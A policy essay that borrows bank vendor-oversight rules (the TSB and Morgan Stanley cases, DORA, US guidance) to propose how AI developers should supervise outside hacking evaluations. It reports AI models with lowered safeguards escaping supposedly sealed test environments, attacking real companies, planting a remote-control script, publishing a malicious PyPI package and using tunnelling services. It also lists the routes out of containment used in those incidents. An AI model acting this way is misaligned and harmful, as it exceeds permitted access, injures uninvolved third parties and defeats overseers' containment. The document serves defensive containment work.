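Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a financial firm. The government introduced it in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in financial regulation. A firm must record each senior manager's responsibilities in a statement and normally needs a regulator's approval before appointing one. A bank must make one senior manager responsible for its outsourcing obligations, although others may oversee individual vendors. The regime is part of the wider Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which also requires firms to check the fitness of less senior staff who could cause significant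 harm.

A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. A failure there does not by itself prove that the manager breached this duty. The regulator considers whether the manager's actions were reasonable for someone in that job, given the risks.

Abarca shared responsibility for TSB's outsourcing obligations with another senior manager, and his share covered the relationship with Sabis. He knew the company well, because he had run its Spanish arm before joining TSB in 2015. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) found that he had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed Sabis after the early services ran into trouble. It also found that he had relied too heavily on the letter of 5 April, even though he knew that some tests were unfinished, and had not asked for an updated version before vouching for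 Sabis to the board. The outstanding tests were completed on 17 April, the date of his statement, but he still had not obtained enough evidence of what Sabis and its suppliers had done.

The PRA did not accuse Abarca of dishonesty or recklessness. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the original November date and that he believed TSB should not move until it was ready. It set the penalty at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early.

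The case is useful for thinking about AI tests because Abarca obtained an assurance from the vendor but mistakenly treated it as evidence that the work was complete.

### How the regime is changing

The British government and the regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government consulted on reforms in July 2025 and set out its decisions in April 2026 in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. Firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval. The government would also remove the Certification Regime and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute, and let the regulators write their own rules on both.

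Some changes did not need new legislation. Most of the first set, including changes to the category of senior manager that Abarca belonged to, took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6*. In October, the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced proposals to significantly reduce the number of roles that face enhanced checks. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people into some posts. In late November, the bill containing the legislative changes had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page.

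The reforms mostly concern how people enter senior posts and how much paperwork firms must keep. The government intends to preserve the regulators' power to make conduct rules, and managers appointed by notification would have the same duties as those approved in advance. An executive in Abarca's position would therefore still have to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

### Morgan Stanley's missing hard drives

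The United States also penalises banks for supervising vendors badly. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million over how they closed two data centres in 2016. The OCC (2020) found that the banks had not adequately vetted their vendor or monitored its work, and had failed to assess the risks of subcontracting. They also lacked a proper inventory of the customer data on the old equipment. Similar problems occurred when the banks retired other devices in 2019.

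Fortune (2022) reported that a moving company sold thousands of Morgan Stanley's devices, which still held customers' personal information, and that they later appeared in an online auction. Morgan Stanley learned that one buyer had its data when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed the bank in 2017. It recovered some of the devices, but not most. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, fined the bank $35 million in 2022.

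The devices had encryption software that would have protected the data, but nobody had activated it. Similarly, nobody had confirmed that the isolation of Irregular's test environments was working. In both cases, the customer could have asked for proof that the safeguards were working before handing over something dangerous.

### Answering to the regulator and paying the bill

A regulator's fine does not determine who should ultimately bear the cost of a failure. Morgan Stanley's $60 million penalty went to the US Treasury, and customers had to pursue their own claims. S&P Global reported that under a separate settlement, customers would receive at least two years of fraud insurance and could apply for reimbursement of up to $10,000 in out-of-pocket losses. Morgan Stanley denied wrongdoing in that settlement.

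How a bank and its vendor divide responsibility between themselves depends largely on their contract. The PRA held TSB responsible for supervising Sabis, but Sabis remained contractually responsible to TSB for its subcontractors' work. A bank can therefore accept full responsibility before its regulator and still ask the vendor to reimburse some of its losses.

The same separation could apply to AI tests. A developer might have to explain a break-in to a regulator and then recover part of the cost from the evaluator whose network was open. The evaluator's promise to pay would not reduce the developer's duty to the regulator. Civil liability law would determine whether the organisation that the model attacked could sue either company.

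This separation is also why regulators don't leave the matter to contracts. If a vendor agreed to cover all of a bank's losses, the bank would have less financial reason to check the vendor's work. A penalty for poor supervision gives the bank a reason to keep checking.

### A developer that relied on an isolated environment

Suppose developers had the same responsibility for outside tests as banks have for outsourced work. A developer gives a model with reduced safeguards to a contracted evaluator, which reports that its test environment is sealed. The environment turns out to have an open internet connection, and the model breaks into a real company.

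The developer would have to answer for the break-in, but the evaluator's mistake alone would not show that the developer had acted unreasonably. A regulator would ask what the developer knew, what it had checked and how it had supervised the test. The TSB notices suggest where a regulator might look for failings.

| What the PRA criticised at TSB | The equivalent in an AI test | What is known about the Irregular tests |
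|---|---|---|
| Accepting a letter of confidence without enough evidence of completed work | Accepting that an environment is sealed without seeing the results of a test | Anthropic told its model that it had no internet access, and this was wrong |
| Agreeing informally to reduce a test | Changing or agreeing network settings without a written record and approval | Anthropic described a misunderstanding about the set-up |
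| Failing to reassess Sabis after early problems | Continuing to use an environment without investigating signs of trouble | A break-in in January went unnoticed until August |
| Failing to rehearse the response to a major outage | Having no tested plan for stopping a run and warning the victims | Neither company stepped in during the break-ins |

If a bank and its vendor had a misunderstanding like Anthropic and Irregular's, the misunderstanding itself would count against the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to define and document which tasks are theirs and which are the vendor's. In cloud computing, for example, the vendor looks after the data centres and hardware, while the bank is responsible for configuring and monitoring its own data. Irregular, the vendor in Anthropic's case, also configured the network for its tests. That arrangement would be acceptable, but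 Anthropic would need to have recorded it and to know how Irregular checked its work.

TSB depended on Sabis for much of its information, but a developer has its own records. Anthropic held transcripts of its model's actions and found break-ins quickly once it searched them. An executive who claimed that the evaluator had not informed the developer would have to explain why nobody had searched the transcripts earlier.

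The executive who answers should be the one who can refuse to run the test. At a developer, this could be the head of security or the person who approves using a model with its safeguards lowered. Approving that use creates the need for containment, so there is a good case for making the same person responsible for both. A purchasing manager would be a poor choice because they might know the contract well but have no authority over the model.

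Giving everything to one executive is risky, though. Abarca led the move to the new platform, managed the relationship with Sabis and vouched for Sabis to the board. An executive who needs the test results before a product launch may also be too willing to accept the evaluator's assurance. Someone outside the launch team should review the evidence of containment.

For a test like Irregular's, I would expect the responsible executive to get a written description of the intended internet access and the results of checks on every route out of the test environment.

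They should also assign someone to watch the early runs, with the authority to stop them. These steps are small relative to the danger, and they would fit into Irregular's short turnaround if the evaluator tested a standard environment in advance and checked only the changes before each round.

The executive might reply that other developers did no better, since four companies had similar incidents. This defence has some force, because the PRA judged Abarca against the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. But a common practice can still be careless when the risk is high, and the defence is much weaker for tests run after July 2026, because every developer now knows that a supposedly sealed environment can be open.

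### Developers mostly lack a supervisor

The most obvious objection to borrowing the rule is that a regulator can inspect a bank, and the bank can lose its licence. Most AI developers have no equivalent supervisor for their outside tests. A rule that developers "remain responsible" would mean little if they had no legal duty to contain a model and nobody could penalise them for failing.

The TSB case shows how much the rule depends on a regulator's powers. The PRA could examine Sabis's letter, Abarca's statement and the board's papers, and publish what it found. Outsiders have no comparable access to what Anthropic and Irregular agreed. METR's investigation partly makes up for this, but it depends on Anthropic's consent, and METR cannot fine anyone.

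Supervision also has limits. The PRA had warned TSB at the start of the project that an outage could be particularly damaging for a young bank, but the outage still happened. The fines came more than four and a half years later for TSB and almost five years later for Abarca. If regulators took that long after a comparable AI failure, the developer would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

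A developer could adopt part of the rule voluntarily. It could name the executive responsible for outside tests, require that person to approve the evidence of containment and publish an account when something goes wrong. Anthropic's July account of its incidents was a step in this direction. This would help, because an executive who knows they will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask harder questions. But the developer would still judge whether its own steps were reasonable.

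The objection is therefore right about enforcement, which would need legislation, though the legislation might not have to be very detailed. The PRA fined TSB for breaching broad duties to act carefully and organise its affairs responsibly, and a similar duty for developers could cover tests that nobody had thought of when it was written.

### Personal blame and honest post-mortems

Personal penalties could also make people less willing to explain what went wrong. Engineers hold blameless post-mortems because colleagues who expect punishment may hide mistakes or describe them vaguely. Anthropic took the same approach in its July account and admitted its own shortcomings. An executive facing a fine might have asked lawyers to remove those admissions.

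The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes the opposite view, arguing in Abarca's case that a firm's ability to learn from incidents depends on proper reporting and accountability. This is plausible, since a post-mortem achieves little if nobody has to carry out its recommendations. But the PRA was justifying a penalty, and it offered no evidence that fining executives makes firms learn faster.

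The two approaches usually concern different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. The PRA fined the executive who had accepted the vendor's assurance, not the engineers who misconfigured TSB's data centres. A developer could likewise promise not to punish any engineer for an honest mistake in a test environment, while expecting a senior executive to show that someone had checked the environment.

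The PRA's case against Abarca drew on internal reports that had recorded concerns about Sabis, including one he had helped produce. Executives who know that such reports may be used against them still have a reason to write less candidly. The PRA also noted that Abarca had cooperated with its investigation but did not reduce his penalty for it. His 30% discount was for settling early.

Personal accountability may also discourage people from taking the job. Several firms told the UK government that it puts off international candidates, particularly Americans. The firms had an interest in lighter rules, but their concern could also apply to AI developers, many of which are American and compete for a small number of experienced security staff.

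A regime for developers could reduce these problems by giving substantial credit for prompt and full disclosure and reserving personal penalties for executives who ignored warnings or never asked for evidence. It could also let the technical review finish before the regulator decides on penalties. Engineers need to know within days how a model got out, because other tests may have the same fault, but a regulator can take longer to decide whether an executive acted reasonably.

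## What should a developer check before and during an outside test?

An executive who must show that they took reasonable steps needs to know which steps count. American bank regulators published a detailed list in 2023, in the same guidance that contains their version of retained responsibility. The guidance is not legally binding, but examiners use it when they review a bank, and an AI developer could adopt most of it with small changes.

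### The five stages of a vendor relationship

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies divide a vendor relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination.

When planning to outsource work, a bank works out why it wants to do so, what could go wrong, whether it has enough skilled staff to supervise the vendor, and what it would do if it had to move the work elsewhere. A developer planning an outside test would similarly ask whether the test needs reduced safeguards or a live network, and who will watch the runs. Before handing over the model, the developer should check that someone is free to watch the runs.

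Due diligence covers the vendor's finances, experience, staff, security, subcontractors and handling of incidents. The agencies warn that knowing a vendor from earlier work is not enough, because the checks should fit the specific activity. An evaluator may design very good hacking exercises but be careless about network security, so a developer has to ask about the environment where the test will run.

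Vendors sometimes refuse to share information or have no track record. In either case, the agencies advise a bank to record what it could not find out, then look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another vendor. If an evaluator keeps its network design secret, the developer could add a control by testing the network from inside.

The bank and the vendor set out their responsibilities in the contract. The bank then monitors the vendor for as long as the relationship lasts by reading its reports, visiting its staff and regularly testing the bank's own controls. Where the risk justifies it, the bank may also test the vendor's controls directly. The agencies expect the people who do the monitoring to have enough expertise and authority to act on what they find.

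Ending a contract means closing connections between the two companies' systems and returning or destroying data. A bank may do this once in ten years, but a round of AI tests ends after a few days, and the model may have left something behind. For example, one of Anthropic's models installed a remote-control script on a stranger's system. At the end of each round, the developer should end the evaluator's access to the model, and the evaluator should confirm that nothing the model created is still running or online.

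### How much checking each test needs

Banks have thousands of vendors and cannot examine them all closely. The agencies ask for the most rigorous oversight where a vendor supports a "critical" activity. An activity may be critical if a vendor's failure would expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances or operations. Each bank decides which of its activities qualify.

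A developer that copied this definition might rate a hacking test too low. The company that a model attacks is usually a stranger, not a customer, and the attack may cost the developer little. The developer would have to count harm to outsiders as a reason for closer checks. A simple version might look like this:

| Type of test | Main danger to outsiders | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions, with no tools | Someone obtains dangerous answers | Limit who can read the transcripts |
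| Hacking exercise in a sealed environment, with the usual safeguards | The model finds an opening, though its safeguards may stop an attack | Test the network whenever the environment changes; search the logs afterwards |
| Hacking exercise in a sealed environment, with reduced safeguards | The model finds an opening and little else stands in its way | Test the network before every round; watch live; stop automatically on any outside connection |
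| Hacking exercise with internet access and reduced safeguards | The model can attack anyone online | Require a senior executive's approval; restrict the sites it can reach; keep a person watching throughout |

Anthropic and OpenAI thought that Irregular's exercises belonged in the third row, but the open connections put them in the fourth. The rating depended on whether the network was closed, which nobody had confirmed. A developer therefore has to test the network before it can decide how risky the exercise is.

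The rating also has to change as models improve. The agencies recommend reassessing each relationship periodically. For AI tests, a sensible time is whenever a new model arrives, because an environment that contained last year's model may have a flaw that only a stronger model can find.

### The proposal to shorten the American guidance

On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the US credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 guidance (OCC Bulletin 2026-46). According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies consider the current text "overly detailed" and want banks to focus on material financial risks and violations of the law.

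The new text would have four parts: assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their size, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. It would leave out the long lists of points to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. Banks would no longer need a complete inventory of their vendors. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify action against the bank. Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do on their behalf.

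The category of critical activities would disappear, and a relationship would instead count as "higher-risk" if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or had a material likelihood of seriously harming the bank's finances. This definition fits AI tests even less well than the current one because it no longer mentions the effect on customers. A model could break into a small company's website without breaching any rule specific to the developer or noticeably harming the developer's finances.

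Banks had asked for somewhat different relief. In May, four trade groups argued in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026) that large cloud and AI companies often refuse to give banks the information or contract terms that regulators expect. They said examiners should not criticise a bank for lacking information that no customer can buy. They also wanted regulators to confirm that a bank need not directly supervise its vendors' subcontractors, and complained that examiners sometimes treated flexible guidance as a fixed checklist.

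The groups also argued that vendors now change their systems so often that a thorough inspection before signing soon goes out of date. They wanted examiners to care less about paperwork and more about whether a bank can monitor risks continuously, contain a failure and trip "circuit breakers" when something goes wrong.

The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners did not want large changes to the 2023 text. Banks told them that its detail helped in negotiations, because they could show a reluctant vendor that regulators expected a particular document. Some banks worried about losing this leverage. Newer vendors also often did not know what a bank had to ask them. The proposal would remove much of the detail that these banks valued.

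AI developers have reason to want checks that are both focused and detailed. The checks should begin with whatever could do the most harm, because a long questionnaire about an evaluator's insurance and staff training could easily have missed Irregular's open connections. Detail matters too, because contracted evaluators are young companies and this kind of testing has few established practices. With a specific list, an evaluator would know what evidence to prepare, and a hurried developer would find it harder to skip a step.

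On the day of the proposal, regulators also announced closer supervision of "core providers", the companies that supply banks' main systems. The regulators complained that these companies sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). How well a customer can check a provider depends on the access it gets, and a small bank may get very little.

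The proposal is still open. The agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), and they plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance only after finishing its replacement.

### Testing the network before each run

The most valuable check on a sealed environment is to try to get out of it. A tester should try this from every machine the model can command, including the targets, because one of Anthropic's models got online through a target machine. The tester should try ordinary web pages, direct connections to IP addresses, software downloads, and DNS (the system that translates website names into IP addresses). They should also try any passwords or keys in the exercise, since a model may use those to open a route that was closed at the start.

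Outside systems can also connect into the test environment. During AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service, which makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. OpenAI reported that the model used it to expose a server holding attack code aimed at software in the exercise. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI found no sign that a real system had contacted the server. A tester who checks only whether the model can download a web page would miss this risk.

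The developer can do part of the test of whether the evaluator's environment is open to the internet itself. Before the real runs, it could set up a web page on its own server and send commands through the model's usual connection to try to open the page from the evaluator's machines. A visit in the server's records would prove that the environment was open, but other routes might exist even if no visit appeared, so the developer would still need the evaluator's results.

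A fixed list of attempts will also miss flaws that nobody knows about, such as the one that OpenAI's models exploited on their way to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two responses to that problem in the company's own research systems. OpenAI designed the isolation so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet, and it is investing in using its models to attack the boundaries continuously. An evaluator could run the same kind of continuous attacks on its own boundaries with the strongest model it is allowed to use. It should also have more than one barrier, because the model under test may be stronger than the one used for the attacks.

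### Names, targets and written settings

Irregular now recommends rechecking invented company names before each run. The check should also cover likely misspellings and variants. In one case, a model moved from the intended name to a different site with a somewhat similar name, where it found publicly posted credentials.

Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by using web addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so nobody can register them. But a model might then guess that the company was fictional and behave differently. The evaluator could instead register a realistic name, so that a model that reached the internet would find a site the evaluator owned. Either method would deal only with the name, so the network would still need to be sealed.

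The evaluator should also confirm that the intended target is working and will stay available for the whole run. This improves the measurement as well as safety, because a model that cannot reach its target may get a low score for a skill it has. OpenAI lists "broken problems" among the standard threats to a valid result, including tasks that fail because a file is missing or a service is unreliable.

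Both companies should then approve one short document for each exercise. It would state whether the internet is on, which machines are in scope, which safeguards the developer has removed, how long the targets will run and how the prompt describes these conditions to the model. The software that starts the exercise could compare this document with the network test and block the run if they didn't match, for example if the document said "no internet" but the test page loaded. Somebody would then have noticed that Anthropic's prompt contradicted Irregular's network.

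### Watching the runs and stopping them

Outside tests can be measured against the rules OpenAI has adopted for its own research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

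OpenAI's rule is to pause an ambiguous run unless there is a reason to continue. This default is sensible because an engineer will be tempted to let the model continue while they investigate, particularly if a deadline is close.

These times are too slow for some attacks, however. Thirty minutes for the alert and thirty for the decision add up to an hour, about as long as Claude Mythos 5's malicious program stayed on PyPI, and fifteen systems installed it in that time. A sealed environment needs an automatic block that cuts an unexpected outside connection immediately. People can then decide whether to restart the run.

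An evaluator with only black-box access could not copy OpenAI's whole system, so the developer would have to watch the model while the evaluator watched the network. Each should be able to stop a run without asking the other, the developer by cutting off the model and the evaluator by disconnecting the machines. They should rehearse both before the first round. Stopping the model will not remove a program it has already published, so the plan also has to name someone to clean up and contact the owners of affected systems.

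OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, although the figure varies widely. An evaluator working for a fixed fee would therefore have a reason to cut back on monitoring. The developer should agree on the cost of monitoring with the evaluator before the work begins and keep it separate from the price of the results.

### What a sample of transcripts can find

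Live monitoring costs money, so a developer may prefer to read some of the transcripts afterwards. That gives weak protection when incidents are rare. Anthropic's July search, for example, covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six.

A reviewer who reads 1,000 runs picked at random sees 0.7% of the total. Each of the six break-ins therefore has a 99.3% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all six are left out is 0.993 to the sixth power, or about 96%. Even a reviewer who recognises every break-in they read has only about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Larger samples raise that chance, but slowly.

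| Runs read | Share of all runs | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 36% |
| 15,400 | 11% | 50% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% |

Finding one break-in is enough to raise the alarm, but warning every victim requires finding all six. To have a 95% chance of doing that, the reviewer would have to read about 99% of the runs. Reviewers also miss some break-ins in the runs they read. If this one recognised only four out of five, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10,000 runs would fall from 36% to about 30%.

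The calculation somewhat understates the chance of catching a break-in by sampling, because the 141,006 runs included tests outside Irregular's environments, and all six break-ins happened inside them. A reviewer who sampled only Irregular's runs would have had better odds. If those environments had accounted for 20,000 of the runs, for example, a sample of 1,000 would have found at least one break-in about 26% of the time. Reviewers therefore have good reason to concentrate on the riskiest tests, though a sample of that size would still usually miss the problem.

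Testing the network works much better than reading transcripts because it can reveal the cause. Irregular wrote that in the vast majority of runs of the matching-name exercise, models stayed inside the simulation even though the environment had internet access. Someone reading those transcripts would have seen nothing wrong, but a tester could have found the fault on the first attempt by trying to open an outside web page from the environment before any model used it.

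Transcripts are still worth reading. Software can search all of them for known signs of trouble, as Anthropic's did once the company started looking, and people can read a sample to find behaviour that nobody thought to search for. But both checks happen after the run, when the damage may already be done.

### Finding time for the checks

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, and some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted as long as 34 hours. In a 48-hour round, a 34-hour run leaves 14 hours for setting up, checking, grading and writing the report. Any check that takes an engineer a day is unlikely to get done on this schedule.

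In their advice on contracts, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies caution banks against performance measures that reward speed or volume "without regard for accuracy, compliance requirements, or adverse effects". A developer is using such a measure if it judges its evaluator mainly on whether the results arrive on time.

The simplest remedy is to start counting the evaluator's time only after the environment has passed its network test. A failed test would then delay the results without putting the evaluator in breach of its deadline. The developer would have to accept the delay, which seems fair, since it chooses the release date and can move it.

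The evaluator could also begin each round with a few dozen closely supervised runs, and start the remaining thousands only after checking the network logs from that first batch. Such a small batch might well reveal a connection to a real website, a target that had shut down or a prompt that did not match the environment, though it would probably not contain a break-in.

Some of the pressure comes from competition between developers, which a better checklist cannot remove. A company that adds two days of checks may release its model two days after a rival. Still, two days is a small delay compared with stopping all cyber evaluations during an investigation, as Anthropic did in July.

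### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular and AISI have both cited realism as the reason to allow internet access during tests. If a test without internet access led a developer to underestimate a dangerous model and release it with weak safeguards, the public would bear the harm that isolation had prevented during the test.

The argument is strongest for skills that depend on the open internet, such as gathering information about a company from scattered public sources. It is weaker when the model only needs a few tools. The evaluator can install those beforehand, or provide a local copy of a software library that the model can download from but not upload to. With a copy of PyPI, Mythos 5 could have installed ordinary programs without publishing a malicious one.

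Internet access can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI warns that a model with a web browser may find the answer to a task, or something close to it, without solving the task. If a model spends hours attacking the wrong company, the test also provides little evidence of how well it can do the exercise it was given.

If a local copy would be too artificial, an evaluator could allow connections to a short list of approved sites. This is safer than an open connection, but the evaluator needs to choose the sites carefully because many useful ones allow uploads as well as downloads. OpenAI reported that in AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a token for the code-hosting site GitHub and registered accounts with outside internet services. AISI judged that the task required none of this, but a filter that allowed everything on GitHub would have permitted some of it.

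An evaluator might instead run most of its tests without internet access and a small number with it. Comparing the scores would show how much internet access affects that model's performance. Limiting the number of connected runs would also reduce the chance of an accident. At Irregular's upper estimate of one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, 50 connected runs would carry a risk of about 0.5%.

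That figure probably understates the risk in an environment with deliberate internet access. AISI counted 19 events beyond the intended task in a single evaluation, and newer models may be more capable of causing harm. A connected run should therefore be an exception, approved by a senior person for a stated reason and watched by someone who can end it. Developers can then report the sealed score as a minimum and say that a model with internet access might do better.

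### Standards for evaluators and their environments

A developer that works with several evaluators would save effort if they all followed the same standard, but the standards published so far deal mainly with other problems.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose rules for letting outsiders test a company's private models. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, with funding from Google and contributions from 39 experts. The framework rates six types of access, from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings, against seven security risks. These include theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

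The framework mainly protects the developer's model from people who might steal or misuse it during a test. None of its seven categories covers attacks by the model on third parties, so an evaluator could guard the developer's secrets perfectly and still have an open network. The method would be easy to extend, however. Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both, and the Irregular tests needed the same kind of assignment for internet access. Assigning a safeguard to both is the risky option because each company may assume that the other has done the work, so any shared safeguard should have a named person in each company.

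OpenAI's May 2026 playbook has a different gap. It helps readers judge whether a score is valid, but it sets no requirements for containment.

After the July incidents, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing within weeks. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk tests, approves internet access and reduced safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, passwords, monitoring, stopping a run and reporting incidents. A bank regulator would want a similar list. OpenAI does not appear to have published the review's conclusions. When it announced tighter controls on its Astra model, it also said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. An evaluator can decline these recommendations unless the developer makes following them a condition of access to the model. Anthropic went somewhat further by asking evaluators to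 commit to a set of safety practices before it resumed outside cyber tests.

OpenAI has also begun to bring some assessors into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The pilot includes a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and a process for resolving disputes. If developers used the same approach for hacking tests, one company would control both the model and the network. That would reduce misunderstandings but would not rule out an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

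The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies behind the 2023 guidance, wants to help create an independent body to certify bank vendors that meet regulators' expectations, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). A similar body for AI evaluators could inspect an environment once on behalf of every developer that uses it, so small evaluators would not have to answer a different questionnaire from each customer.

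Certification would suit the slower-changing parts of an evaluator's work, such as staff training, monitoring tools and the procedure for stopping a run. It is much less suited to network settings, which can change between exercises, so a developer with a certified evaluator would still need to test the network before each round. Under the 2023 guidance, banks can rely partly on certificates and shared inspections, but they should check that the certificate covers the service they are buying, and they remain responsible for the result.

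## What should the contract say, and what are audit rights worth?

Many of the checks a developer wants to make need the evaluator's cooperation. For example, the evaluator holds the network logs and can refuse to share them, or charge extra for them, unless it has agreed otherwise. A developer can negotiate this cooperation much more easily before it signs the contract than after its model has broken into a third party's database. Banks have the same problem with their technology vendors, so Article 30 of the EU's DORA requires certain clauses in those contracts.

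### What DORA requires in a technology contract

Under DORA, an EU law, a financial firm and its vendor must put their rights and obligations into one written document. Some clauses are required in every contract for technology services, while others are required only where the vendor supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance.

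| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A complete description of the service and its expected level | Precise targets that the firm can monitor |
| Security | Protection of data; where the vendor works and stores data | Suitable security measures; contingency plans that the vendor tests |
| Incidents | Help at no extra cost, or at a price agreed in advance | A duty to report anything that might seriously affect the service |
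| Access and inspection | Cooperation with the firm's regulators | Access, inspection and audit by the firm, its appointee and its regulators |
| Subcontracting | Whether the vendor may subcontract critical work, and on what conditions | No further clause |
| Termination | Rights to end the contract and minimum notice periods | No further clause |
| Exit | Return of the firm's data if the contract ends or the vendor fails | A transition period in which the vendor keeps working |

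DORA does not bind AI developers. If a developer used it as a model, a hacking test with reduced safeguards would belong in the stricter category, because a failure can badly hurt outsiders. A set of written questions about viruses might need only the basic clauses.

The clause on incidents would be especially useful. To understand how its models had got online, Anthropic needed to know how Irregular had configured its machines. Irregular cooperated with that review, but another evaluator might have been slower or started negotiating a fee while the victims waited. The contract can prevent that negotiation by setting the price in advance.

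The exit clause fits AI tests less well. A bank may need months to replace a payments vendor, so DORA makes the vendor keep working during the move. But a developer that discovers an open network wants the work to stop immediately. Its contract should let either company suspend a round at once and settle in advance what happens to the fee, so neither loses money by being cautious.

Under Article 28, a financial firm must be able to end its contract with a vendor after a significant breach, or when the vendor has shown weaknesses in managing technology risk. A developer could include both grounds in its contract with an evaluator. A right to terminate for any reason would be more troubling, because the developer could use it against an evaluator that reported unwelcome findings.

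### DORA's rules for hired hackers

DORA also covers penetration testers, who resemble AI evaluators more closely than ordinary technology vendors do. Financial firms that regulators select must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which skilled testers attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. Like AI evaluators, these testers deliberately do something dangerous to find out how bad a real attack would be.

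A firm may use only testers with proven technical skill who hold an accredited certificate or follow a formal code of conduct. They must provide independent assurance, or an audit report, on how they manage the risks of the test. They also need full professional indemnity insurance (which pays claims arising from a professional's mistakes), including cover for misconduct and negligence. The firm must limit the risk that the test damages data or disrupts its own business, its trading partners or the wider financial sector.

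Most of this would transfer easily to AI tests. The important difference is consent. A bank agrees to an attack on its own systems, but the companies that Claude and the other models broke into had not. An AI evaluator's insurance would therefore have to cover harm to third parties as well as to its client.

### American guidance leaves the terms to the bank

The 2023 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies suggests similar contract terms but doesn't require them. In some respects it is more detailed than Article 30. It suggests that when a vendor reports a security breach, the report should estimate the effect on the bank and its customers and specify what the vendor will do about it. A contract may also provide for joint rehearsals of a breach, require notice when key staff leave, and state who pays for audits. The guidance also covers indemnities, liability caps and insurance,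 which Article 30 leaves out.

A bank that cannot get the terms it wants should work out what risk remains and whether it can accept that risk. It might choose another vendor, do the work itself or negotiate alongside other banks. Small banks often have little choice. The OCC's *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025) announced a request for information on the problems community banks face with their main technology vendors, including contract terms and fees.

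Compulsory clauses help small customers somewhat, because a vendor that wants European banks as clients has to accept the clauses. They also create paperwork. Somebody asked ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, whether vendors may charge a financial firm "merely for signing" a contract update that DORA requires. ESMA lists the question as rejected, so it gave no ruling. Some vendors have made the process cheaper by writing one standard document for all their financial customers, as the Dutch internet company BIT did with its *DORA Addendum*.

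In AI testing, by contrast, the developer usually has more bargaining power, because evaluators need its permission to test at all. A large developer could probably get almost any clause it asked for. The greater danger is that it won't ask, because both companies are in a hurry and negotiating firewalls would delay the results. Compulsory minimum terms would still help, because no developer could gain a few days on its rivals by skipping them.

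### What an inspection can find

An audit right lets a customer, or someone it appoints, examine the vendor's systems and records. Customers use it in several ways and learn different things from each.

For an on-site inspection, the customer agrees a date and a list of systems with the vendor and sends people who understand those systems. The inspectors interview engineers, compare the documented settings with those on the machines, and ask for the complete records of a few past jobs. They may also test some of the controls themselves. Afterwards they list the faults and agree deadlines for fixing them. DORA requires financial firms to decide in advance how often to inspect and what to examine, according to the risk, and to check that the auditors have the right skills if the technology is complex. An auditor who could confirm that an evaluator had a network policy, but could not test a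 firewall, would have been little use at Irregular.

An inspection can also expose other customers' secrets. Irregular tests unreleased models for competing developers, so an OpenAI engineer with unrestricted access to its logs might learn what Google's next model can do. DORA lets financial firms and vendors agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. The contract can also name an outside auditor, who would see everything but report only on containment.

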